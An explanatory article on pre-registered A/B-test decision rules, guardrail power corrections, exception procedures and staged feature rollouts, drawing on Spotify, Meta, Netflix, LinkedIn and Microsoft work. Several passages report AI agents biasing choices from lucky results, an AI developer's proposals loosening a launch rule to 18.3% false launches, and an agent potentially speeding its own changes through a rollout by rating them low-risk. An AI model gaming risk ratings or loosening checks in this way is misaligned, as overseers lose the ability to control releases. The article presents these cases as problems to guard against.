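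Some agents write down a lesson after each task and read it before the next. A lesson drawn from a lucky or unlucky result could influence later decisions. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each offering two tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%.

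In one condition, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log, then chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, it did so 0.4% of the time, although the log included the failure in both cases.

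Most of the effect came from tasks where the log contained no statement that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure could be evidence of a current fault, so switching tools was not always a clear mistake. A chance failure influenced the next choice made by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and four other models. Any such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others was below the study's limit of 10 percentage points.

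The comparable case in product experiments is a good idea that fails to win its test. At 80% power, this happens to 20 of the company's 100 good ideas. If an agent concludes from one of them that customers don't care about shorter checkout forms, it may steer the team away from later versions that would have worked. Nakayashiki's tasks were much simpler, with two tools and a single lesson, so the 11.6% is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

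The opposite case is a lucky success of the worse tool, which resembles the KEEP ratchet more closely. The lesson written after such a success had almost no measurable effect on the next choice, although Nakayashiki cautions that this does not prove it harmless. Changing the instruction for writing lessons also helped. The rate after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1% when the instruction used the same wording after success and failure and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change.

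### How people compare

People p-hack too, and the agents' errors look different when compared with theirs. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) studied 2,101 commercial experiments, using each test's daily results and end date. The tests ran on Optimizely in 2014, before the platform introduced statistics that account for repeated looks at the results. Tests just above and just below a significance threshold have almost the same evidence, so a sudden jump in stopping at the threshold suggests that the threshold itself caused people to stop.

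One study of A/B tests estimates that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Among the tests stopped this way, the share of significant results with no real effect rose from 33% to 40%. An earlier version of the study, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2018), put the share of experimenters who stopped this way at 57%, so the estimate seems sensitive to the method. The earlier version suggests that some people stop early because they don't understand the statistics, and others, such as an agency that tests its own campaign, because they benefit from reporting a win.

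Another study, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), found almost none of this behaviour in 2,482 tests that 245 online retailers ran between 2014 and 2017. If retailers had stopped tests as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, the final p-values should have clustered just below that threshold. There was little or no sign of clustering, even though the platform moved a result to an "actionable" section of the dashboard at exactly that point. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected even modest p-hacking. The two studies looked at different thresholds and kinds of data, so both may be right about the customers they studied.

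How often people p-hack in A/B tests is therefore unsettled, and none of these studies gave people and agents the same task. There is little direct evidence that agents read results worse than people do, but agents clearly let a person try more analyses in an afternoon.

AI agents can also be more thorough than people. A product manager in a hurry may read the gain on the dashboard and never compare the group sizes, while Meta's agent has to request the integrity check every time. Such a check may also protect the conclusion. In Balani and Panda's experiment, one summary described an apparent effect that had another cause, and stated that the effect had failed a robustness check. None of the 120 answers based on that summary drew the wrong conclusion, whatever the prompt. This is only one data pattern, but it is a reason to put check results next to the gain instead of on a separate page.

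A company can also record an agent's search by keeping every request the agent receives and every tool it calls, whereas an analyst who tries 20 versions of a chart in a spreadsheet may remember only the one in the presentation.

Meta now uses these records to audit finished sessions for searches across metrics or periods, data exclusions added after the fact, and plans to extend a test after seeing its results. Such a search is acceptable for finding a bug but not as the basis for a launch. Experimenters still make the launch decision, and they should follow the criteria fixed before the test.

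Daley and colleagues do not report how many problems the audit finds. The audit examines completed sessions, so it can come too late to stop a launch, and it can't cover what a user does with the numbers outside the agent. Criteria fixed beforehand help even when the audit misses a problem. If the shop has written down that the decision depends on purchases by all customers over 14 days, then a good week in one country, whoever found it, can't justify releasing the page.

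## Fixing the decision rule before the experiment starts

A pre-registered rule helps only if it leaves little to decide once the result is in. For example, the rule "Release the new checkout page if it does better" leaves open which measure has to improve, how long the test runs and what happens if nothing changes.

### What the rule has to contain

The shop has to write down its success metric and the smallest gain it cares about, its guardrail metrics and their margins, and how many users or weeks it will wait for before reading the result. It also has to describe the analysis in enough detail that two people, or two agents, would get the same answer from the same data. Validity checks, such as a comparison of group sizes, determine whether the result counts. The shop must also choose an action for every outcome, including a null result, in which no metric clearly moves, and a mixed one,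 in which purchases rise but so do failed payments.

Most teams wait for an experiment's results before deciding how to act on them, according to Harry (2025) in *Make Decisions Before Experimenting*, an article for the testing platform Eppo. Harry, who used to run data and research at Twitch, uses the term "decision pre-registration" for agreeing beforehand which results would lead to which action. Five metrics that can each rise, fall or stay flat have 243 possible combinations, too many to discuss one by one, so he starts from the possible decisions and asks the decision-maker which results would justify each. If no likely result would change the decision, the company can skip the experiment.

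This conversation has to include the person who really decides. In some companies the product manager is officially responsible for the decision, but someone more senior makes it. If that person never agreed to the rule, the argument will start again when the result arrives.

The food-delivery company Deliveroo (2025) gives a sample rule for a new row showing restaurants the customer has ordered from before. The team will release the row if customers use it more and overall conversion rises, with no statistically significant decline in any health metric. This is much better than a rule like "release it if it does better", but a team can meet the last condition by collecting too little data to detect a decline.

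### Spotify's rule

Spotify closes that gap by asking for evidence of safety. Under the rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, the company ships a change only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior, meaning the data rule out a loss larger than its margin.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
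4. No quality check finds a significant fault in the experiment.

A metric can pass the second condition but fail the third. Suppose the shop accepts up to 50 milliseconds of extra loading time, and a large test finds that the new page is 20 milliseconds slower, give or take 11. The whole range is within the margin, but it is also above zero, so loading time fails the third condition and the page doesn't ship.

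Schultzberg and colleagues test guardrails both ways partly to protect against margins that are too generous. But a large enough test will detect even trivial harm, and then the margin no longer matters. A company can avoid this by sending such cases to a person, as *AgentX* does with moderate guardrail damage.

### Why guardrails need more power

Spotify corrects for multiple comparisons by dividing the significance threshold α by the number of success metrics, because any one of them can make a useless change look good.

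Guardrails don't need this correction because a change has to pass all of them. For example, a page that raises failed payments by exactly the margin will pass the payment test by mistake at most α of the time. Requiring it to pass a loading-time test as well can't raise that chance.

Missed effects are the opposite case, because a good page can fail any of the tests. Suppose the shop has one success metric and two guardrails, each with 80% power, and the tests are independent. A good page passes all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the shop would reject nearly half of its good changes. With ten guardrails, a good page would pass all the guardrail tests less than 11% of the time.

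The remedy is to give each test more power. If β is the acceptable chance of missing a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each test needs a power of:

1 − β / (G + 1)

For the shop, β is 0.2 and G is 2, so each test needs 93.3% power. The page then passes all three about 81% of the time if the tests are independent, and at least 80% of the time if they aren't, because the three 6.7% chances of failure add up to 20%. The extra power raises the sample for the purchase test from 90,000 users per group to about 137,000.

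The last two conditions in Spotify's rule add a few more ways for a good change to fail, because a check can raise a false alarm. Schultzberg and colleagues set a total false-alarm rate, α₋, and divide it equally among all the checks. Following their proof, the acceptable chance of a miss in each success or guardrail test becomes:

β* = (β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1))

With a total false-alarm rate of 1%, β* is 6.4%, so each test needs 93.6% power instead of 93.3%. The guardrails account for nearly all of the correction.

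Schultzberg and colleagues also simulated a rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. Without correction, only 26% of good changes shipped. Tightening the false positive thresholds alone raised this to 32%, and the full correction raised it to 86%. With the full correction, 4.2% of changes that had no effect shipped, within the 5% limit. When the metrics were strongly correlated, the correction gave 95% power, so a company with such metrics would include more users in its experiment than it needs.

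### A rule for the checkout page

The shop could write the following before its next test, assuming that 1% of users now have a failed payment and that the page loads in about two seconds.

| Part | What the shop fixes |
|---|---|
| Success metric | Share of users who buy; smallest gain worth detecting, 0.4 percentage points |
| Guardrail metrics | Share of users with a failed payment, margin 0.15 points; average loading time, margin 50 milliseconds |
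| Duration | Full weeks until each group has 140,000 users |
| Analysis | All assigned users, one reading at the end, 95% confidence intervals, no excluded days |
| Validity checks | Group sizes match the planned split; the groups bought equally often before the test |
| False alarms | 0.2% for each of five checks: purchases, two guardrails and two validity checks |

If the first test took two weeks to reach 50,000 users per group, this one takes about six. The shop can still stop early if the page does serious damage, because stopping for harm can't create a false win.

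For the decision, the shop takes the first row that fits.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| A validity check fails | Disregard the result, find the fault and run the test again |
| The confidence interval for a guardrail extends past its margin | Hold the page, fix it and test again |
| Purchases are up, but a guardrail is significantly worse within its margin | The head of product decides |
| Purchases are up, with p below 0.01 | Release the page |
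| Purchases are up, with p from 0.01 to 0.05 | Repeat the test with newly assigned users and release if the page passes again |
| Anything else | Keep the old page |

The first test's p-value of 0.04 would have led to a repeat test, even if the test had included enough users. The third row is less strict than Spotify's rule, which would block the page. Three possible results show how the rule works, with loading time unchanged in each.

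| | Clear win | Damaged guardrail | Null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers, old page and new page | 10.0%, 10.4% | 10.0%, 10.4% | 10.0%, 10.1% |
| p-value | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| Failed payments, old page and new page | 1.00%, 1.02% | 1.00%, 1.20% | 1.00%, 1.00% |
| Interval for the rise in failed payments, in points | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.12 to 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.07 |
| Decision | Release | Hold and fix | Keep the old page |

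In the second case, the new page has 560 more buyers and 280 more users with a failed payment. The checkout rule has no exchange rate between the two, so the shop holds the page. A product manager could argue that the page is still ahead, and might be right, but the shop should have settled that before the test, when it could have written a rate into the rule. Harry gives the example of a team that accepts a 1% fall in new accounts for every 10% fall in fraud.

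In the third case, the interval for the change in purchases runs from −0.12 to 0.32 points, so the page almost certainly doesn't deliver the gain the shop was looking for. Results like this make up much of the value of testing. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 64% of the company's experiments yield enough valid information to guide a decision, far more than produce a winner.

The same null result could justify a release if the shop had a different aim. For example, the shop might want to retire the software behind the old page and be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.2 points to do so. The data rule out a loss that large, so the new page would pass. Harry has seen many teams ship after a null result, often for principled reasons like this one, while others prefer to avoid maintaining a feature with no visible benefit. Both policies are reasonable, but a team that picks one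 after seeing the data can justify whatever it already wanted to do.

### Releases that only need to do no harm

Many companies approve technical changes such as software migrations when the confidence interval for the effect contains zero. In the Meta paper *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that this rule rewards bad tests. A small test has a wide interval that nearly always contains zero, while a very large test can lead a company to reject a change because of a negligible loss.

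They propose to decide by expected loss, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of that harm. If m is the observed gain and s its standard error, the expected loss is:

s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula treats all effect sizes as equally plausible before the test.

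In the shop's null result, m is 0.10 points and s is 0.114. The chance that the new page lowers purchases is about 19%, and the average loss if it does is about 0.06 points, so the expected loss is 0.012 points. If a test with only 5,000 users per group showed the same gain of 0.10 points, the chance of harm would be 43%, the average loss if harm occurred would be about 0.44 points, and the expected loss would be 0.19 points, sixteen times as much. Both intervals contain zero, so the usual rule would allow both releases.

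Alcain and colleagues block a launch if the expected loss is above 1% of the metric and send it to reviewers if it is between 0.3% and 1%. Under this rule, the large test passes with an expected loss of 0.12% of purchases, and the small one fails with 1.9%.

The evidence for these thresholds is thin. They come from 17 past experiments at Meta, of which an expert committee had launched 14 and blocked 3. The researchers chose the 1% threshold to match those decisions, and nobody knows whether the experts were right. A simpler rule based only on the probability of harm matched the committee equally well, because all 17 tests had similar precision. The argument for expected loss therefore depends on the mathematics, which is sound.

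### Choosing a rule by its record

A company with many past experiments can also ask which rule would have served it best. The winner's curse inflates the estimate for each candidate rule if the company simply adds up the measured gains of the changes it would have released under that rule. Adding more old tests doesn't remove this bias.

In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid this by choosing the winner with one set of users and measuring its gain on another. For the checkout test, they would split the users at random into, say, ten parts and apply the rule to nine of them. If the new page wins, they measure its gain in the tenth part, whose users had no influence on the choice. They do this ten times, holding out a different part each time, and average the results. Repeating the procedure for every past test gives an estimate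 of the rule's cumulative return. The estimate is slightly too low because the rule uses only nine tenths of the data, and splitting the users into more parts reduces this error.

The researchers used the method on 123 past tests at Netflix. The company was choosing versions by a proxy metric, a quick measure that stands in for a slower long-term goal. The researchers compared this rule with two alternatives based on a new proxy. The alternative that Netflix adopted picks the version with the largest gain on the new proxy, if the gain on either proxy is significant. It would have increased the total improvement in the long-term goal by an estimated 33%. The naive method made this rule look far better than the other alternative, but the corrected estimates for the two were about equal.

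The p-values for the 33% were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the new rule would not have passed a conventional significance test. Chou and colleagues considered the evidence good enough because the possible gain was large and switching rules was easy. They had also tried several rules that they don't report, and the best of several candidates tends to look a little better than it is. If 123 tests at Netflix leave this much doubt, a company with 30 past tests can't expect to tell two similar rules apart.

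The method also assumes that one release doesn't change the effect of another. In its basic form, it counts a release with no effect as zero, which favours lenient rules unless the company subtracts the cost of building and maintaining each change. Researchers disagree about whether companies should use stricter or looser thresholds than 0.05, and a company can at least use this method to examine the question with its own data.

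### Rules on commercial platforms

Several testing platforms let customers store a decision rule and apply it automatically. The details here come from the companies' own documentation, which covers what the products do but not whether they improve decisions.

In Eppo's *Experiment Protocols*, an administrator writes a reusable template with a primary metric, optional guardrails, a run time and a recommended decision for each combination of results. The recommendation can be to roll out the winner, extend the test, discuss the result or not roll out. Teams can use one protocol for ranking changes, where they want strong evidence of a gain, and another for technical migrations. They can override the end date and the recommendation, though Eppo suggests they record why they ignored the recommendation.

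The recommendation can appear before the end date if a metric becomes significant. This is safe with Eppo's sequential method, which allows repeated checks of the results. With a fixed sample size, extending the test would violate the plan, so Eppo's *Recommended Decision Defaults* replaces "extend" with "discuss".

GrowthBook has two ready-made sets of criteria, and customers can also write their own. According to GrowthBook, "Clear Signals" requires every goal metric to improve and no guardrail to fail, while "Do No Harm" requires only that no metric is significantly worse. "Do No Harm" has the same weakness as Deliveroo's last condition. GrowthBook's *Experiment Decision Framework for Automated Shipping Recommendations* lists the statuses that appear during a test: the number of days left, "Ship now", "Roll back now", or "Ready for review" when the results are mixed. In its example, a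 checkout redesign with a target effect of 5% gets "Ship now" on day ten, when the interval for the gain runs from 3% to 11%.

The target effect, the smallest gain worth detecting, largely determines when GrowthBook makes a recommendation. The default is 10%, far above the typical gains of under 1% that Kohavi and colleagues reported. A shop that keeps the default would often get a recommendation from a test that is much too small. According to the documentation, an interval from 0% to 20% is also precise enough for a 10% target. If the true gain were 10%, a test with that precision would produce a significant result only about half the time.

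GrowthBook's customers can change the criteria and the target for each experiment, so a company that wants real pre-registration should lock these settings when the test starts, or at least log every change. Datadog's *Standardize Experiments with Protocols* describes a partial safeguard on another platform, where edits to a template affect only experiments created afterwards.

### When an agent rewrites the rule

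Locking each experiment's rule doesn't stop the rule from becoming looser between experiments. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) had an AI developer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, try to improve a launch rule. The rule ran on GrowthBook's statistics engine and decided simulated A/B tests for a shopping app. In each of ten rounds, the AI proposed one change to help the rule detect more good features without approving more useless ones.

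When the system adopted every proposal unchecked, the rate of false launches reached 18.3%, against a target of 5%. Checking each proposal once at a fixed confidence level is not enough either, because the chance of adopting at least one bad proposal grows with the number checked. If each bad proposal has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

Sun and colleagues freeze each proposed version of the rule and run it on newly simulated tests in which the feature has no effect. They adopt it only if they are confident that its false launch rate is below 4.52% in every scenario. The required confidence rises with each proposal, so the risk of ever adopting a bad version stays below 0.5%, however many proposals follow. With this check, the false launch rate was at most 4.4%, and the rule kept 96% of the power the best valid changes would have given it.

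This guarantee covers only situations like those in the simulations, so it gives no protection if real data have a fault that nobody simulated, such as missing logs. The shop can still use the same method before it approves any rule. It can simulate a few thousand tests of a page that does nothing and a few thousand of a page that breaks payments, then count how often the rule would release each page.

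The same caution applies when a language model performs part of the analysis. Sun and colleagues cite a hypothesis-testing agent whose false positive rate rose from 8% to 78% on one benchmark when Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those models are old, but a rule that specifies its metrics and thresholds is still incomplete if it doesn't specify the agent's version.

### What a written rule misses

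A rule covers only the harms that somebody thought of. If the new checkout page doesn't work with screen readers, blind customers can't buy anything, but they may be too few to move the purchase rate. If the shop changes its payment provider the week after the test, the result applies to a page that no longer exists. Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that their rule doesn't suit every case, such as decisions that depend partly on outside factors the experiment can't model. Deliveroo goes further and treats experiments as a guide to decisions, alongside user research, the season and the experience of its managers.

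Schultzberg and colleagues accept that decision-makers always know things that aren't in the test, but want companies to put as much of this knowledge as possible into the rule. Teams sometimes leave out a guardrail metric because it would need too many users, then let it influence their decision anyway, even though nobody has worked out how often it will mislead them.

A rule can also use the wrong metric. Chou and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises clicks without making anyone stay subscribed. Clicks still look like a good proxy for loyalty, because users who click a lot also tend to stay. A team that follows a rule based on clicks will make the same mistake every time, whereas a person might notice that the winning headlines are getting worse.

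Some rules are so loose that almost any variant can pass. A team that wants to ship can list ten success metrics and require only one of them to improve, or allow failed payments to double. It can also keep submitting new variants until one passes the guardrails by luck, a problem that Alcain and colleagues call the "safe" winner's curse. Pre-registration exposes these tricks by putting the rule in writing, but somebody has to read it critically before the test. Simulating a useless page is a good way to check the rule.

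### Exceptions

Since no rule covers everything, people need a way to depart from it. Without a formal one, they will do it informally, by reopening the analysis until the result fits. The shop could use this procedure:

1. The person who wants an exception writes down the result, the action the rule requires and the action they want instead, before anyone changes the release.
2. They give a reason that the rule didn't take into account, such as the change of payment provider. A better result in one country or one week doesn't qualify.
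3. A second person, who didn't work on the change and gets no credit for releasing it, approves or refuses the request.
4. The shop records both names, the reason and a date for checking how the decision turned out.
5. Every quarter, the shop counts its exceptions, with releases against the rule separate from holds against it.

For the third step, the company can use records such as Meta's session audits to check whether someone searched for a win before making the request. Statsig's *Decision Framework* describes a similar control on another testing platform. Its recommendations aren't binding, but a company can require a review when someone ships a version the framework didn't recommend, or ships anything when the recommendation was to discuss. The documentation doesn't list a review for shipping after a "Do Not Roll Out" recommendation. If the documentation is literally correct, the setting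 misses the most important case, so a customer should test that case before relying on it.

The count matters because a few exceptions can undo the test's protection against useless changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, 22.5 useless ones win by luck and 897.5 ideas fail to win. If managers release 5% of those failures as exceptions, chosen no better than chance, they add about 44 useless changes and one good one. The company then ships about three times as many useless changes as it would if it released only the winners. Managers with real outside knowledge will do better than chance, and the follow-up date in the fourth step lets the company check whether its managers do.

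*Why we use experiment quality as the main KPI* (2021) describes how Booking.com checks whether teams registered the expected outcomes in advance, kept to the planned duration and made a decision in line with their shipping criteria. Frequent departures from the rule don't prove that people are cheating. If teams keep departing from it for the same reason, the rule is probably missing something, and the company should change it for later tests.

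### Is approving the rule already the decision?

An investor who tells a broker to sell her shares if the price reaches $50 has made her decision before the broker sells. The head of product who approves the checkout rule is in much the same position. She knows what the page is, which results will lead to its release and how much harm to payments she is willing to risk. Once the data are in, the only remaining step is to calculate whether they meet the rule. Harry describes pre-registration in nearly the same way, with the decision-maker confirming that a given result would lead to a given decision.

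On this view, a second approval after the test is redundant and harmful, because it lets the approver change her mind for reasons she would have rejected beforehand, such as the months her team spent on the page. It also weakens her responsibility for the rule, because she can approve it carelessly and plan to look properly later.

The counterargument is that she approved a description of possible results, and the actual result may contain something the description left out. Unlike the investor's order, which depends on one number, the checkout rule has to account for everything she might care about. Harry concedes that a team can't map every possible outcome to a decision, and that decision-makers can feel they lose autonomy when they commit in advance. If the head of product learns on the day of the release that a competitor's checkout page has leaked card numbers through the same software,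 her earlier approval is no reason to go ahead.

Templates further weaken the claim that a manager made the decision. A manager who approved a protocol for "all checkout changes" last year has not considered this page. She has delegated the decision, so it would be misleading to record that she made it.

The claim is therefore right if four conditions hold. The approver must have the authority to release the page, and she must have approved the rule for this particular change. The result must fall in a row with a definite action, not the row that sends the decision back to her. And nothing important can have changed since she approved the rule. Under these conditions, she has made the ship decision, and a program or an agent that releases the page is carrying it out. Anyone who signs off afterwards only has to check that the analysis followed the rule and that no new fact has made the rule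 out of date, because she has already decided whether a gain of 0.4 points is worth a release.

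## Staged rollout and the permissions that control it

The checkout rule determines whether the shop releases the new page, but not who may raise the share of customers who see it or how quickly. The shop also has to show the page to some customers before it has any test results. A ramp raises that share in small steps, which limits the damage a bad page can do during both the test and the release. A program or an agent can carry out these steps under separate permissions.

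### One step of a ramp

Suppose the shop plans to show the new page to 1% of its customers, then 10%, then the 50% that its test needs, and finally everyone. The step to 10% has five parts:

1. Entry condition. The page has passed its check at 1%, nobody has changed its code since, and an engineer is on call.
2. Exposure. The feature flag sends the new page to a random 10% of customers. Another 10% with the old page serve as the control group.
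3. Waiting period. The shop leaves the share alone for a fixed time that includes its busiest hours.
4. Check. A program compares failed payments, loading time and group sizes.
5. Decision. The shop advances to 50%, holds at 10% or rolls back to the old page.

A hold is for unclear results, and it needs a deadline, or the page can sit at 10% for months.

The shop has about 50,000 customers a week, and 1% of them normally have a failed payment. What a one-week check can detect depends heavily on the share:

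| Share with the new page | Customers who see it in a week | Failure rate the check would catch 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 1.3% |

A page that doubles the failure rate would probably pass the check at 1%, where it causes about five extra failures in a week. The check at 10% would almost certainly catch it, after about 50 extra failures. Releasing the page to everyone at once would cause about 500.

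### How LinkedIn decides when to advance

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes a method that LinkedIn developed because its ramps were slow and inconsistent. The company ran over 5,000 experiments a year. An average experiment went through four steps of about six days each, and in 2015 staff used more than 300 different sequences of ramp percentages. They waited about as long at 5% as at 50%, although a 5% step can reveal little besides serious harm.

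SQR (speed, quality and risk) divides a ramp into phases. The early phases balance speed against risk, and the phase at 50% balances speed against the quality of the measurement.

| Phase | Purpose | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Limit the damage from a bad change | Until the risk looks small |
| 50% | Measure the effect | At least a week |
| Between 50% and 100%, optional | Check that the servers can cope | A day or less per step |
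| About 5% of users keep the old version, optional | Measure long-term effects | Usually more than a month |

The measurement happens when 50% of users receive the change because the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users who receive it. At 5%, the variance is more than five times as high as at 50%.

Staying at a low percentage is also less safe than it seems. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Running it for two days at 50% costs 1% of a day's revenue and reveals the loss, whereas two weeks at 10% costs 1.4% without revealing it. One week at 10% is more likely to give a significant result than two weeks at 5%, probably because a second week brings back many of the same people. When LinkedIn asked its staff which was more likely, most chose the two weeks.

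**The test for advancing.** LinkedIn defines the risk of ramping to a share q as:

R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users, and r is the share of traffic affected. The functions g and h raise very small values of r and q to a fixed minimum and leave other values unchanged. The ramp can advance to q if R(q) is no higher than a tolerance, τ. The people responsible for each metric set τ by deciding how much harm to that metric they would accept from any one experiment in a day.

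Suppose the shop would accept a 0.5% loss of daily purchases. All purchases go through the checkout page, so r is 1. If the new page lowers purchases by 2%, the risk is 0.2% at a share of 10%, which is tolerable, and 1% at a share of 50%, which is not. A page that lowers purchases by 20% would lower total purchases by only 0.2% at a share of 1%. But with a minimum of 5% for q, the formula gives a risk of 1% and the ramp stops. LinkedIn added the minimum because it doesn't want to give even a few users a terrible experience.

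The formula uses the absolute value of δ, so a large improvement also counts as a risk. This makes sense when the improvement comes from a bug, such as a page that raises purchases by submitting every order twice. But the method can also stop a change because it works better than expected.

Since nobody knows the true δ, a program tests it every day with a sequential method. It compares two hypotheses, that the risk is tolerable and that it is too high. For each, it finds the effect size that best fits the data and calculates how probable the data would be. It then weights both figures by the prior probability of each hypothesis, which comes from the experimenter's own risk assessment:

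L(safe) = P(safe) × fit(safe) / (P(safe) × fit(safe) + P(risky) × fit(risky))

If L(safe) is above 1/1.2 (about 83%), the program recommends advancing to the largest safe share among 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. If L(risky) is above 1/1.01 (about 99%) for every available share, it recommends stopping. Otherwise it waits another day. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, the ramp advances when the measured effect is about 1.8 standard errors inside the limit and stops when it is about 3 standard errors beyond it.

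These thresholds give a risky change at most a 20% chance of passing and a safe one at most a 1% chance of being stopped. LinkedIn favors speed here because it has other systems that find bad experiments quickly.

If the experimenter's prior rates a change as more than five times as likely to be safe as dangerous, L(safe) starts above 83%, and the ramp advances unless the data suggest harm. An agent could therefore speed its own changes through the rollout by rating them as low-risk.

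If the test is still inconclusive on day seven, the program recommends advancing. This default is reasonable with LinkedIn's traffic, but it would be dangerous at the shop. After a week at 1%, the shop has 500 customers in each group, and the new page would have to cut purchases by more than half before the test stopped the ramp. A small company should hold the ramp when the test is inconclusive, or start with a larger share of customers.

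LinkedIn watches over a hundred metrics for most experiments. It stops the ramp if any metric is clearly too risky, after correcting for the number of metrics, and advances the ramp if at least 80% of the metrics are clearly safe. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that the 20% limit still holds with many metrics.

At 50%, the program waits a week and then checks for statistically significant harm. It uses the usual 0.05 threshold for the few most important metrics and a stricter one for the rest. It doesn't require improvement, so a checkout page with no benefit would pass. SQR can control the ramp, but the shop still needs its own rule for deciding whether the page is worth releasing.

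An experimenter who wants the software to carry out the ramp automatically enters a risk level, a maximum share and a due date. Site reliability engineers, who keep LinkedIn's services running, review the plan with other people responsible. Once they approve it, the plan becomes read-only, so nobody can loosen it during the ramp. The software then follows the program's recommendations without further approval until the experiment reaches its maximum share or passes its due date.

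Xu and colleagues tested the method by replaying 484 past experiments. After one day at 5%, it recommended advancing 58% of them, and none of those recommendations changed with seven days of data. In a replay of the full early phase, 71% of the experiments reached 50%, in a median of 12 days, which cut the time by about half. The method stopped the other 29%. They think many of those experiments were meant to change metrics.

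The replay supports the claim about speed better than the claim about safety. All 484 experiments originally ran at 50% for at least a week, so the sample leaves out any that people stopped early because of serious harm. A recommendation that stays the same from day one to day seven also isn't necessarily right, particularly since undecided cases count as "advance" on day seven.

### Evidence from Microsoft Office

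Microsoft releases new versions of Office to successive groups of users, which it calls rings. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes running an A/B test inside each ring. Without a control group, a team can only compare a metric before and after a release, and it can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more.

| Ring | Users | Time | Main condition for advancing |
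|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and volunteers | Up to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no guardrail worsens by more than about 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | The same guardrail limit, and no drop in use of the product |
| Customers who chose early access | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | The feature's own metrics improve and nothing else worsens |
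| All customers | Up to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | A success metric or one of the feature's own metrics improves |

A monitor alerts the team when a metric moves past a preset limit. Teams can also have the system stop the rollout automatically if the effect is "extremely harmful", meaning a dramatic decline in key metrics.

Xia and colleagues examined several hundred Office rollouts from 2018. In the two employee rings, a guardrail metric moved significantly in 35% of rollouts, mostly by 10% to 50%. The movement appeared within three days in 79% of those rollouts and within seven days in the rest. The researchers estimate that another week would have revealed a significant movement in only 3% more of the rollouts, partly because it would have added only about 20% more users. In the two customer rings, guardrail metrics still moved in about 30% of rollouts, usually by less than 10%.

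These figures are good evidence that large effects appear quickly and that the early rings miss smaller ones. But not every movement was harmful. Even at the researchers' strict p-value threshold of 0.01, a rollout with 20 independent guardrails would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers also had no comparison group of ordinary phased rollouts, so their claim that such rollouts would have missed most of the problems is based on experience.

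One of their examples shows why some results need a person, since a program could have held the rollout but couldn't have thought of the team's solution. The Word team tested a new default view for Android phones, and most of the early-access customers who commented liked it. In the test, engagement rose only among people who edited documents, about 30% of users, and fell among those who only read them. Switches to the other view within five seconds of opening a document also became 13% more frequent. The team redesigned the feature so that a document opened in the new view by default only if the user had last closed it in that view.

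### Why rollback needs less permission than release

A company can reasonably let software restore the old checkout page without approval while requiring a person to approve the release of the new one. Customers were using the old page until recently, so its faults are known. If the rollback was a mistake, the company loses some benefit until it tests the new page again, whereas a mistaken release can go on doing harm until somebody notices. Rollbacks are also more urgent, because harm accumulates while the company waits for approval, and an improvement can usually wait until a manager is available.

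This argument assumes that rollbacks are rarely mistaken, work quickly and undo the change. Any of these can fail.

Suppose a ramp has three stages and five guardrails, and each guardrail has a 1% chance of a false alarm per stage. If these chances are independent, the monitor will interrupt about 14% of harmless changes. That is acceptable if the team tests the change again. In the AWS reference design, however, the agent is instructed to treat any rollback as a failure and retire the flag. It may try again only if the cause was outside the monitored metrics, such as an unrelated application error, so a good change that triggered a false alarm would be lost.

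AWS demonstrated a rollback by simulating a spike in errors. When the rollback happened, the dashboard showed an error rate of 0.507% for the new version and 0.498% for the old one, with about 500 users in each group. If the rate counts users with errors, the difference is far less than one user. The demonstration shows that the rollback works, but not that the monitor can distinguish harm from random variation.

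Even when a flag can be switched in seconds, the servers behind it may take much longer to recover. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in February a faulty configuration change caused many requests to its Gemini models to fail. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. They rolled the change back and added capacity, but full recovery came almost two hours after the failures began.

Turning off a feature flag can also cause an outage. In May 2025, according to Google Cloud (2025), a configuration change disabled one by mistake and contributed to almost nine hours of trouble with virtual machines. A rollback is safe only if the old version still works, so the shop should test the switch in both directions before the ramp. If the new page closes a security hole, rolling back reopens it, so a person should decide whether to roll back.

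**Lasting effects.** Some changes leave something behind even after every customer is back on the old page.

| Change | What remains after a rollback | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The new page saves addresses in a new format | Orders that the old page can't read | Make both pages able to read both formats until the ramp is over |
| The new page shows a wrong, lower price | Orders the shop must honour or cancel | Have a person approve prices, and limit the number of orders in the first stage |
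| The shop emails customers about the new page | The emails | Send them after the ramp, in small batches |

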